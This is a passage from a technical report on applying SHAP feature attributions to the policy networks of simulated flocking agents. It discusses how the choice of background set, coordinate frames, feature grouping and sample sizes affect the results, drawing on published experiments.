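In a prey's observation, many of these combinations are geometrically impossible. The table gives some examples, with positions relative to the prey.

| Kept from the explained observation | Filled in from the background set | What the network receives |
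|---|---|---|
| Second-nearest predator at a distance of 3 | Nearest predator at a distance of 6 | A "nearest" predator that is farther away than the second |
| Nearest prey at (1, 0) | Second-nearest prey at (1, 0.1) | Two prey in almost the same spot |
| *x* = 4 of a neighbour at (4, 3) | *y* = 0 of an empty slot | A neighbour at (4, 0), where neither observation had one |
| The prey's own position, beside the left wall | A neighbour 5 units to the left | A neighbour outside the arena |

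Sometimes a model fails visibly on such inputs. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a loan model that has no output for a customer with good credit and a failed credit check, because that combination cannot occur. Marginal filling still produces the combination, which leaves the SHAP values undefined for both customers in the example. A policy network outputs a turning rate for any 41 numbers, so impossible inputs cause no visible failure.

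*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) uses one of several partial repairs. It fills the hidden features only from the *k* training examples closest to the explained one on the known features. This approximates the conditional formula, so it can also credit features that the network ignores. In a flock's log, the closest examples will often be the same prey's observations from a few time steps earlier or later. An analyst would have to exclude that stretch of the log, or all *k* examples would come from a single situation.

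*RelShap* (2026) describes a method by Taufiq and colleagues that uses a classifier to exclude unrealistic inputs, so the explanations depend on how good the classifier is. For a flock, simple rules could exclude some of these inputs without a classifier, by checking whether the neighbours are in order of distance, whether any two overlap and whether all are inside the arena.

Sorting the filled-in neighbours by distance again would restore their order with very little computation, but it could move the predator that the analyst kept in the nearest slot to another slot. Its SHAP value would then no longer belong to "the nearest predator".

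### The toy prey with other background sets

The background set changes the result even when every filled-in observation is possible. For the toy prey with turning rate −*b* × *n*, the observation being explained is again a near predator on the left, and the action is −1.

| Background set | Baseline | Value of *b* (side) | Value of *n* (nearness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
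| Predator always near, on either side | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Predator always on the left, near or far | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Every row uses the same policy and explains the same observation. If the predator is near throughout the background set, replacing nearness with a background value always restores its original value of 1, so nearness gets no credit. Likewise, if the predator is always on the left in the background set, its side gets no credit. The marginal and conditional formulas agree on all three sets, so the choice between them does not affect these results.

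Merrick and Taly prove a result that makes these changes easier to follow. A marginal SHAP value equals the average of the values that an analyst would get by using each background observation on its own. For the toy prey, these are:

| Single background observation | Action there | Value of *b* | Value of *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, left | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Near, right | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Far, left | 0 | 0 | −1 |
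| Far, right | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All four rows average to −0.75 and −0.25, the two "near" rows to −1 and 0, and the two "left" rows to 0 and −0.5. The choice of background set therefore determines how much weight each of these comparisons gets.

A background observation identical to the explained one contributes only zeros to the SHAP values, and a near-copy contributes values close to zero. A log with small time steps contains many near-copies, which is a good reason to take the background set from other episodes, as Remman and colleagues did for their robot arm.

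Features with the same value in most of the background set also get less credit. Merrick and Taly show this with a model that recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. Both conditions play the same role in the rule, but 90% of the applicants are male and only 50% are good lifters. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP's formula gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. In a flock, if a predator is almost always in view, its presence there would get little credit.

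Averaging can also hide an influential feature if it pushes the action up in some comparisons and down in others. When Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in one hour, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, but it had the largest attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. The same could easily happen with neighbours' positions, since a prey may turn either way, so the spread of the individual attributions should be checked before a feature is called unimportant.

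### Which question each background set answers

SHAP values explain why the policy's action differs from its actions on the background observations. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that analysts should choose these observations according to the question they want to answer. For a flock, the usual options compare as follows.

| Background set | Why does the prey make this turn, rather than ... | Main drawback |
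|---|---|---|
| Random draws from all agents and times | ... the group's average turn? | Perhaps no prey ever makes the average turn |
| Draws from one agent | ... the turn this agent makes on average? | It contains fewer distinct situations |
| Draws from one phase of an episode | ... the average turn in that phase? | Features that hardly vary in that phase get almost no credit |
| Cluster centres | ... roughly the group's average turn? | The centres may be impossible observations |
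| One fixed neutral observation | ... the turn in that one situation? | The result depends on what counts as neutral |
| Data from earlier policies | ... the current network's average turn in situations that earlier versions met? | The trained agents may no longer meet these situations |

Pooled background observations are a sensible default for ranking features across a group with a shared policy. But the policy's average action over them can be a strange baseline. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the data may contain no case whose output equals the average. For example, the prey swerve hard left or hard right and never swim straight ahead, even though that is their average action.

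A narrower set of background observations can answer a more useful question. Merrick and Taly explained why a lending model rejected a borrower with a high income. The borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an average attribution of 0.00 when the background was all applicants, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when it was only accepted applicants. An analyst who wants to know why a prey turned right rather than left could likewise use only observations from moments when a predator was near and the prey turned left.

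Background observations from one agent make most sense when agents have different roles or stay in different places, such as at the edge of the flock. Observations from one phase suit questions about that phase. But in a tight flock the nearest neighbour is always close, so its closeness will get little credit even though it may be essential to the behaviour. Nearness got little credit for the same reason in the set where the toy predator was always near.

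A single neutral observation needs no sampling, but the choice can be arbitrary, as the toy prey shows. The prey swims straight ahead when the predator is far away, so either "far" observation could pass as neutral. SHAP gives all the credit to nearness if the background has a far predator on the left, but all of it to the side if that predator is on the right. Sarpong and Commey list the all-zeros vector among the common choices. For the prey, this vector would represent a motionless animal at the origin of the arena with no neighbours. It gives a clear comparison with how the prey would act alone, but a zero is neutral only if the network treats it as an empty slot.

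Many training algorithms store observations from earlier policies. The analyst can run the current network on them, so the outputs are up to date. But these observations do not follow the trained agents' steady-state distribution, and they may include random exploratory moves and opponents with outdated tactics. They can help show how the network responds to a wide range of inputs, but they are a poor guide to what drives the trained agents' everyday behaviour.

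### Averages of padded slots and angles

Analysts often shrink a large background set with *k*-means clustering, which sorts the observations into *k* groups and replaces each group with its average. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, point out that a compressed background set defines a different characteristic function, so its SHAP values estimate a different quantity from those based on random draws. In their loan data, *k*-means gave stable values, but they were farther from the full-data result than the values from random draws. Engelhardt and colleagues found clustering more accurate for simulated robots, but those robots had no slots for neighbours, which are a particular problem for averaging.

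Suppose a cluster contains two observations, one with a neighbour at (10, 0) and one where that slot is empty and holds (0, 0). Their average is (5, 0), which puts a neighbour at half the distance, where neither observation had one. If one observation instead has a predator at (0, 4) and the other has one at (0, −4), the average is (0, 0), the code for an empty slot, so the averaged observation contains no predator even though both originals had one nearby.

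Angles have a similar problem because they wrap around. Mi and colleagues measure headings from −180° to 180°. Two neighbours with headings of 179° and −179° point in almost the same direction, but their headings average to 0°, the opposite direction. Averaging the sines and averaging the cosines of the headings, then converting the result back to an angle, avoids this, but it gives no usable direction for two headings that are exactly opposite.

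Software does not correct these errors automatically. The clustering function in interpret-community's `interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans` module, which is based on SHAP's, weights each centre by the number of observations it represents. By default, it also rounds each feature of a centre separately to the nearest value in the data. As a result, *x* and *y* may come from different neighbours, and an average heading of 0° moves only to the closest logged heading. Replacing each centre with the closest complete logged observation would guarantee a possible scene.

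Using a single average observation as the background raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes that DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, originally used the average input as its only reference. The paper proves that the correct method is to compute SHAP values using each background observation as the reference, then average the results.

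The share of empty slots in the background set also affects the attributions. In an income model studied by Merrick and Taly, more than 90% of people had no capital gains, including the person whose prediction was being explained. When they drew hidden features uniformly from the whole range of possible values, almost every reference person had capital gains, and that feature received an attribution of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the references came from the real data. A background set in which every slot holds a neighbour would likewise give empty slots attributions much larger in magnitude than a background set drawn from the logs would.

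### Why the coordinate frame matters

A position's coordinates can have different SHAP values depending on which way the axes point. Suppose the frame turns with the prey's body, so that *x* is the predator's distance ahead and *y* its distance to the left. A prey with the policy *a* = −*y* turns away from the side the predator is on. The SHAP value of *y* is the average of *y* in the background set minus *y*. The SHAP value of *x* is always zero because the policy doesn't use *x*, even if the predators are spread symmetrically around the prey and all observations are independent.

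Now describe the same behaviour in a frame fixed to the world, with *x* pointing east and *y* north. The network also needs the prey's heading θ, measured from east, to work out which side the predator is on. The policy becomes

$$a = x\sin\theta - y\cos\theta$$

Assume that *x*, *y* and θ are independent in the background set, that *x* and *y* average zero, and that all headings are equally common. The table shows two scenes in which a predator is one unit to the prey's left and the action is −1.

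| Scene | World frame: *x* | World frame: *y* | World frame: heading | Body frame: ahead | Body frame: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey faces east, predator to the north | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Prey faces north, predator to the west | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

In the world frame, *x* and *y* swap roles when the scene rotates by 90°. If the policy steers the same way in both scenes and the logs contain each equally often, every SHAP value of *x* has a counterpart of the same size for *y*, so their average magnitudes are equal. This holds for any policy with this symmetry, provided that the background set has it too. Only symmetry under 90° rotations is needed, so the result also applies to a square arena whose opposite edges join up.

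The quarter turn also reverses the sign of one coordinate, but this doesn't change the Shapley values. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that re-encoding a feature on its own, without losing information, leaves them the same. The result doesn't cover a switch between world and body frames, because the new coordinates mix several old features.

A gap between *x* and *y*, like the one Mi and colleagues found in their prey agents, is therefore expected in a body frame. In a world frame, it suggests that the policy or data set lacks the symmetry, or that the sample is too small.

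Re-encoding can also matter when it loses information. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), Hwang, Bell and others found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that sorting a continuous feature into bins can substantially change its SHAP importance, even for a fixed classifier. In the 2026 paper's own tests, binning ages changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases but materially changed the SHAP attribution in most cases. An analyst who rounds a neighbour's bearing to "front", "left", "right" or "behind" should expect similar changes.

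### Treating a neighbour as one player

Often we want to know how much a particular neighbour matters, not how its attribution is split between *x* and *y*. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) uses groups of features as the players. The Shapley formula stays the same, but each group is either known or hidden as a whole.

Treating each neighbour's position and heading as one group and the prey's own five numbers as another reduces the 41 features to 13 players, and the number of coalitions from 2.2 trillion to 8,192. With 100 background observations, evaluating every coalition takes at most 819,200 runs of the network, about four times as many as KernelSHAP uses by default for 41 separate features. Evaluating every coalition removes the error from sampling them.

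A group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its features' individual Shapley values. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two are equal under the conditional formula if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group. Neither condition is likely to hold for a prey's policy, because neighbours move together and the prey's response to one predator depends on where the others are.

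Treating a neighbour's position as one player instead of two can change its share of the attribution. If the action is the product of the neighbour's *x*, its *y* and the prey's own heading, all independent with an average of zero, then the average action is zero until all three are known. Each feature therefore gets a third of the action, so the two position coordinates get two thirds in total. If they are grouped as a single player, they get half.

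The Owen value also respects groups but still gives each feature its own number. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, it uses only the joining orders in which the members of a group follow one another. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) gives the formula for feature $i$ in a group $G$ with $s$ members, when there are $m$ groups in total:

$$\omega_i = \sum_{R}\sum_{T \subseteq G\setminus\{i\}} \frac{r!\,(m-1-r)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{t!\,(s-1-t)!}{s!}\,\bigl[v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T)\bigr]$$

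$R$ is a set of $r$ other groups, $Q_R$ contains all their features, and $T$ contains $t$ features from $i$'s own group. The features of any other group are added all together or not at all, while those in $i$'s group are added one at a time. In the example, *x* and *y* each get a quarter of the action and the heading gets half, so the position's total equals its value when treated as one player.

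Grouping removes the *x*–*y* gap, but the choice of frame still matters. In the two scenes above, the predator's position, treated as one player, gets −0.5 in the world frame and −1 in the body frame, because in the world frame the credit is split between the predator's position and the prey's heading.

Grouping each neighbour's features prevents some impossible arrangements, but not all. It stops KernelSHAP from combining one neighbour's *x* with another's *y*, or some features of a neighbour with some of an empty slot. The Owen value still requires such combinations when it divides credit within a group. With either method, neighbours taken from two different observations can overlap or appear in the wrong order.

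An analyst can avoid these arrangements by removing neighbours instead of filling in their values. The remaining neighbours move up, and zeros fill the free slots at the end. Zeros represent an unknown neighbour poorly, but they are appropriate here because the slots are meant to be empty. The Shapley value then measures the contribution of the neighbour's presence rather than of information about its position. If more than six neighbours are in range, the simulator must also supply the next nearest one.

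Research on predicting the movements of pedestrians and vehicles treats whole agents or their interactions as players, with the accuracy of the prediction as the payoff. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) calculates how much each surrounding agent helps or harms a model's prediction of a vehicle's path. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) separates the effect of the target's own past from that of its interactions with others. The models it tested used only the target's past on standard benchmarks, but used interactions to some extent in a task with richer social behaviour. Shapley values for whole agents can thus show that a model ignores the target's neighbours.

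### The memory of a recurrent policy

A recurrent policy summarises earlier observations in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next. An analyst can keep the hidden state fixed, treat it as one additional player, or hide parts of the sequence of past inputs, as *TimeSHAP* does (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020).

Suppose a predator has just left the prey's range, and the prey keeps turning right at a rate of −1 only because of its memory. If the analyst keeps the hidden state fixed, every filled-in observation produces the same turn. The baseline is then −1 and all SHAP values are zero, so the SHAP values don't show that memory caused the turn. If the analyst instead treats the memory as a player, and the average action over the background set is 0, the memory gets a SHAP value of −1. The background set must then also contain hidden states, each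 stored with the observation the network received at the same moment. Adding the memory to 13 groups for the current observation gives 14 players and 16,384 coalitions.

A single value for the memory does not show which past event mattered. TimeSHAP therefore replaces either one feature at all time steps or all features at one time step with their averages from the training data. To limit the number of coalitions, it first divides the sequence into an older and a more recent part and computes the Shapley value of each. It moves the dividing line back until the older part's value falls below a threshold, then treats everything before that line as one player.

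Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a network that detects bank account takeovers. For sequences that the network flagged as fraud, they could shorten the part explained in detail to 10% of the original length, and the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. The network's score matters mainly at the end of a sequence, whereas a policy acts at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP for intensive-care patients and explains the output at each time step from all inputs up to that step.

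For a flock, the main complication is that the animal in a given slot changes over time. The nearest predator now may have been the third nearest ten steps ago, so hiding the "nearest predator" throughout the sequence hides parts of several predators' paths. To hide one predator, the analyst would have to track it in the simulator and hide whichever slot it occupied at each step. Replacing a single time step also makes neighbours jump across the arena and back, which the network never encountered in training. Taking a continuous stretch from another episode limits the jumps to the ends of the stretch, but the prey's present position still would not follow from the past in its memory.

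## Experiments on how many samples are needed

A SHAP analysis of a policy has three sample sizes, which are easy to confuse because authors often refer to any of them as "the number of samples". For a prey with 41 features, they might be:

| Sample size | Example | Error that a larger number reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Background observations, $N_b$ | 100 | Chance error in the average action for each coalition, including the baseline |
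| Coalitions per explanation, $M$ | 2,130 | Error in the regression that turns those averages into SHAP values |
| Explained observations, $N_e$ | 1,000 | Chance error in feature rankings and other averages of SHAP values |

The policy network runs about $N_b \times M \times N_e$ times, or 213 million times here. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 loan applicants with 100 background observations and 1,024 coalitions, which took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S GPU, or about 10,700 model runs per second. At that speed, the prey analysis would take five and a half hours, though a small policy network may well run faster.

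Explaining more observations can't make up for a small background set, or vice versa. Each SHAP value stays as inaccurate as before, and the errors don't average out because KernelSHAP uses the same background set for every explained observation. If that set happens to contain too many observations with a predator nearby, KernelSHAP consistently underestimates the contribution of nearness.

Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL networks do most of their computation during training, and they can keep up with a policy that is still learning. In the small Mastermind game, the error stayed fairly low when the explanation networks were updated 10 or 50 times per policy update. With only one or two updates, it rose sharply whenever the policy improved quickly.

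### Background sizes from 1 to 1,000 in six control tasks

Engelhardt and colleagues tested the background size directly on control policies with continuous actions. They trained one agent for each of six simulated tasks. One agent lands a spacecraft, and the other five move robots that swim, hop, walk or run. They recorded 10 episodes per task, which gave 10,000 observations for each robot and about 1,700 for the lander.

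Background sets of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 observations were taken from each log, either at random or as *k*-means cluster centres. Each set was used to compute SHAP values for the same 1,000 observations from other episodes, and every run was repeated five times. The values from the largest set served as the reference. Each difference from the reference was divided by the standard deviation of the action, and the error is the root mean square of these scaled differences over all features and actions. An error of 0.1 means that a SHAP value is typically off by a tenth of the action's standard deviation.

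The errors fell along nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, so Engelhardt and colleagues fitted a power law to each. The last two columns give the errors these laws imply for 100 background observations.

| Task | Features | Actions | Error, random draws | Error, *k*-means | Random, 100 | *k*-means, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | $0.53\,N_b^{-0.53}$ | $0.54\,N_b^{-0.83}$ | 0.046 | 0.012 |
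| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | $0.38\,N_b^{-0.60}$ | $0.23\,N_b^{-0.97}$ | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | $0.50\,N_b^{-0.51}$ | $0.38\,N_b^{-0.71}$ | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | $0.42\,N_b^{-0.47}$ | $0.36\,N_b^{-0.64}$ | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | $0.23\,N_b^{-0.49}$ | $0.15\,N_b^{-0.57}$ | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | $0.23\,N_b^{-0.44}$ | $0.12\,N_b^{-0.43}$ | 0.030 | 0.017 |

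According to these laws, about 10 cluster centres are as accurate as 100 random draws for Swimmer, and about 25 are for Ant.

The exponents for random draws are all close to −0.5, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_b}$. Merrick and Taly's confidence interval is based on the same law. If the values from single background observations have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average over $N_b$ independent draws has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N_b}$. For the toy prey, the single values for the predator's side were 0, −2, 0 and −1, which have a standard deviation of 0.83. With 100 random background observations, the SHAP value of −0.75 would have a standard error of 0.08. Reducing that to 0.008 would take 10,000 observations. Cluster centres do better because they spread over the whole log, while random draws can bunch up in one part of it.

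Engelhardt and colleagues were surprised that so few observations sufficed for robots with many features. The square-root law helps to explain this, because the error depends on how much a SHAP value varies from one background observation to the next, not on the number of features. Dividing an action among 27 features also tends to make each SHAP value and its error smaller.

They considered a background set large enough if its error was well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values. Five observations met this standard in every task, but the standard is lenient. For the lander, the fitted law gives an error of 0.23 with five random draws, almost a quarter of the standard deviation of the engine's thrust. An error of that size may be small enough to show the overall shape of a feature's effect, but it could easily reverse the order of two features of similar importance.

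The advantage of clustering is also less certain than the table suggests. A reference set of 1,000 random observations would have a sampling error of about 0.006 for Swimmer, if the fitted law holds at that size, and the clustered sets could not then have come within 0.003 of it. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore probably used 1,000 cluster centres as the reference, in which case the small errors mainly show that smaller clustered sets give similar results to a larger one. In the loan data of Hwang and colleagues, where the complete training data was the reference for both methods, the *k*-means values were three to eight times farther off than those from random draws.

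For Ant, explaining 1,000 observations took roughly two to six hours of processor time across all background sizes. Making the background set a thousand times larger only about tripled the time, probably because much of the work, such as fitting the regressions, doesn't depend on it. Clustering took tens of seconds.

### How many independent observations a log contains

The reference set of 1,000 observations came from the same 10 episodes as the smaller sets. The experiment therefore measured the error from using fewer observations from those episodes, but it could not measure how much the SHAP values would change with 10 different episodes.

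That second error is probably small for some of the tasks. The Swimmer robot repeats the same stroke about every 35 time steps, and the standard deviation of its total reward over 100 episodes was less than 1% of the mean, so its logs differ little from one another. For Ant, the standard deviation was 14% of the mean, so 10 episodes could easily include too many or too few bad ones.

A flock has no regular stroke, and its situation changes slowly. Suppose that the correlation between two observations falls by a factor $\rho$ with every time step between them. The effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average, is then approximately

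$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

If the correlation from one step to the next is 0.95, 500 steps are equivalent to about 13 independent observations (500 × 0.05/1.95). At a correlation of 0.99, the number drops to 2.5.

The earlier calculation for 50 prey recorded at the same moment has a matching general form. For $N$ agents with a correlation of $r$ between any two, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

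The effective number of prey never exceeds $1/r$, however many prey there are. With $r = 0.5$, the effective number is about 2 for both 50 prey and a thousand. If the prey move more independently, with $r = 0.1$, the effective number for 50 prey is 8.5.

Now combine both kinds of dependence in a log of 50 prey over 500 steps. If the correlation between two prey at different times is the product of the two correlations, the effective sample size is about 13 × 2. That makes roughly 25 independent observations out of 25,000. The standard error of a SHAP value has one part from the limited log and one from drawing only $N_b$ observations out of it:

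$$\text{error} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}}+\frac{1}{N_b}}$$

The table compares this total error with the part that a thinning experiment would detect.

| Episodes recorded | Background size | Error from thinning alone | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.10σ | 0.22σ |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.20σ |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10σ | 0.12σ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03σ | 0.07σ |

When all the background observations come from one episode, using ten times as many reduces the total error by only about a tenth, although a thinning experiment would show a large improvement. Recording nine more episodes almost halves the error without increasing the number of policy runs that SHAP needs.

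The correlations in this example are assumptions, and real ones depend on the flock and the feature. An analyst can avoid estimating them by computing the SHAP values several times, each with a background set from different episodes. The spread of the results then includes both errors.

### Why studies of independent data recommend more

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) reached a more cautious conclusion in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a neural network on records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions to predict which patients would die. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 different background sets and used each to explain the predictions for 13,476 patients. They computed these explanations with SHAP's explainer for neural networks instead of KernelSHAP.

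The variance of the SHAP values for age, summed over all patients, fell from 153 with 100 background patients to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. The drop between 100 and 1,000 patients is close to the tenfold decrease in variance that the square-root law predicts.

Rankings were harder to stabilise. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and compared the rankings in pairs, using two scores. The first measures whether the same features fall in the same quarter, and the second measures whether neighbouring features in a quarter appear in the same order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

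| Background size | Same features in each quarter | Same order within each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

The most and least important features kept their ranks better than those in the middle. Yuan and colleagues advise using as many background observations as possible, even the whole training set. Computing time grew in proportion to the background size, so they suggest timing a run with 100 observations first and scaling up from there.

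The two studies agree on how quickly the error falls, but they give different advice, partly because they used different standards. Engelhardt and colleagues asked whether the SHAP values were roughly right, and five observations can be enough for that. Yuan and colleagues wanted the same ranking every time, which even 1,000 observations did not fully achieve.

Hwang and colleagues found that these standards can give very different results. On credit data with ten features, they explained a neural network's predictions repeatedly, each time with 100 new background observations. An applicant's most important feature differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. A measure of the overall distance between the SHAP values barely reflected these changes, and Engelhardt and colleagues used the same kind of measure. On two smaller data sets, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% of the runs, so the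 number of background observations needed also depends on how close the top features are in importance.

Rankings based on averages over many explained observations can stabilize with fewer samples. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) tests KernelSHAP on models of alkali-activated slag, a cement substitute. The features' average importance and their order were very similar with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background observations.

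The advice also differs because each new patient adds independent information, so a larger background set brings the SHAP values closer to those for the whole patient population. With a log from only a few episodes, a larger set mainly brings the SHAP values closer to those for that log. The advice to use more background observations still applies to a flock, but the observations have to come from more episodes.

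### A test with three bidders

The closest experiment to a multi-agent test comes from online advertising. Chen (2023), in *From Kernel to Permutation Estimator*, trained three bidders at the same time in a simulated auction and explained the bids of one of them. A bid is a continuous action, and the bidder observed eight features of each advertising opportunity. Chen compared KernelSHAP's values with exact values calculated over all coalitions. Accuracy is 100% minus the average relative deviation from the exact values.

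| Background set | Accuracy | Time for 200 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 800 random observations | 88% | 7 h 4 min |
| 80 random observations | 62% | 43 min |
| 80 cluster centres from the 800 | 67% | 56 min |

Clustering helped a little, but much less than it did for the robots. The larger background set took ten times as long, so the time grew in proportion to the set's size, unlike for Ant.

The 12% deviation with 800 observations is odd. Eight features form only 256 coalitions, and KernelSHAP's default budget covers them all, so coalition sampling should not be the cause. The deviation may arise because the bidder draws its bids at random from its policy, so the same input can produce different bids. Explaining the mean bid would remove this source of error.

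The auction also lacks the dependencies that make a flock difficult. Chen drew the eight features independently for every auction, so the bidder's observations didn't depend on earlier ones or on the other bidders' actions. No published experiment appears to have varied the background size for a group of agents that move together and observe one another.

### Better background sets of the same size

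Compression methods are meant to improve accuracy for a given number of background observations. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) use kernel thinning, which selects a small subset to resemble the full data set as closely as possible. They measure resemblance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages over the two sets, for any function in a chosen smooth class. They prove that the error in a coalition's payoff is at most a constant times this discrepancy.

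Thinning reduced KernelSHAP's error by about 40% on four of the five main data sets, compared with random samples of the same size. Across a wider range of data and explanation methods, it often needed only a third to a half as many observations as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Thinning 20,000 observations to 128 took less than a second.

Kernel thinning should suit a flock better than *k*-means because it selects real observations, so it can't create the averaged neighbours and headings that make cluster centres unreliable. But the version that Baniecki and colleagues used measures similarity by the Euclidean distance between input vectors, so it handles angles as badly as averaging does. An analyst should therefore put the features on comparable scales and replace each heading with its sine and cosine for the selection step.

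Thinning doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. In the credit data of Hwang and colleagues, the top feature differed in 32% of the pairs of runs with thinning and 43% with random draws. For a flock, the bigger limitation is that even a perfectly compressed background set only reproduces the log. In the example with one recorded episode, thinning could reduce the part of the error that depends on $N_b$, but the total error would stay at about 0.20σ.

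### How the choice of coalitions changes the result

Even with a fixed background set, KernelSHAP can give different values in each run because each run samples different coalitions. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) explained the same prediction of a 16-feature model 20 times, with 200 coalitions each time, and kept the four most important features from each run. The overlap between the selected features was 0.74, where 1 would mean the same four every time. The SHAP library currently keeps ten features by default, which creates the same risk for the prey, since a feature's value can become zero when another run selects a different ten.

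Kelodjou and colleagues trace the instability to the order in which KernelSHAP picks coalitions. They group coalitions into layers, where layer 1 contains every coalition with exactly one feature known or one hidden, layer 2 contains every coalition with two known or two hidden, and so on. KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition in a layer only if kernel-weighted random sampling would draw each one at least once on average. It then samples at random from the remaining layers.

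For the prey's 41 features, layer 1 has 82 coalitions and layer 2 has 1,640. The default budget of 2,130 could cover both. But after layer 1, only about 330 of the remaining 2,048 draws would fall in layer 2, so KernelSHAP samples layer 2 and all higher layers at random.

The stable version by Kelodjou and colleagues completes the layers in order and samples at random only within the last one. If the budget exactly covers a whole number of layers, every run gives the same values. For the prey, completing layers 1 and 2 would take 1,722 coalitions, about a fifth fewer than the default.

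Repeatable values can still be wrong. With layer 1 alone, the method gives each feature the average of two contributions, one when it joins first and one when it joins last:

$$\tilde\phi_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{j\})-v(\emptyset)+v(F)-v(F\setminus\{j\})\bigr]$$

It then spreads any remainder equally among all features so that the values add up correctly. Suppose an action is the product of three independent features that each average zero, and the policy ignores a fourth feature. Each of the three first gets half the action, for a total of one and a half times the action. The correction then subtracts an eighth of the action from every feature's value, so the ignored feature gets a SHAP value of minus one eighth of the action instead of zero.

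In tests against exact SHAP values, the layer 1 values explained at least 98% of the variance on average for models of Boston house prices, but only 2% for a random forest trained on credit-card data. A prey's turn depends on combinations of positions and headings, so using layer 1 alone would be risky.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives error bounds for KernelSHAP and for LeverageSHAP, a variant with different sampling probabilities. For $n$ features, on the order of $n \log^4 n$ coalitions are enough to control the secondary error terms for KernelSHAP, and $n \log^2 n$ are enough for LeverageSHAP. Both grow far more slowly than the $2^n$ coalitions of an exact calculation. The bounds don't specify the constants, so they don't give the number of coalitions needed for a prey's 41 features.

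Other estimators use the evaluated coalitions more efficiently. The estimator used in *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) fits a simple model to the coalition payoffs and computes Shapley values from that model, then estimates a correction from the differences between the model's predictions and the actual payoffs.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) proposes a method that never draws the same coalition twice. Its accuracy was similar to that of the improved KernelSHAP in the *shapr* package, but the uncertainty of each value is easier to estimate. That uncertainty falls to zero once the sample includes every coalition, which is feasible for the prey if each neighbour counts as one player. This holds only for a fixed background set, so a different log could still give different values.

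### How many observations to explain

A feature ranking also depends on which observations the analyst explains, because each feature's importance is its mean absolute SHAP value over those observations. If the standard deviation of the absolute values is about equal to their mean, 1,000 independent observations give a standard error of 3% of the mean. The log of 50 prey has an effective sample size of 25, so the standard error is 20% even if the analyst explains all 25,000 observations. Two features whose importance differs by 10% could then easily swap ranks in another episode.

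*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checks the stability of its model summaries with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the explained observations with replacement. For a flock, the analyst should resample whole episodes instead of single observations. Otherwise, the bootstrap would treat 25,000 nearly redundant observations as independent and make the ranking look much more certain than it is.

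Explaining more observations also does not reduce the bias that comes from taking absolute values. Negative errors become positive, so random error inflates the importance of weak features. For example, if a feature's exact SHAP value is always zero but sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.03, its mean absolute value will be about 0.024. Only a better background set or more coalitions can reduce this bias.

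## Experiments that hide a feature or rebuild the policy

Larger samples make SHAP values more precise, but they don't show whether a feature affects how well the agent performs. SHAP values for an action explain only that action, and Beechey and Şimşek attribute the return separately. To test whether the features that influence an agent's actions also affect its return, researchers have hidden features from trained agents, trained new agents without them, and replaced the original policies with simpler ones.

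### One importance score for several actions

A single ranking of features requires a way to combine the SHAP values for different action dimensions. Engelhardt and colleagues define the importance of feature $j$ as

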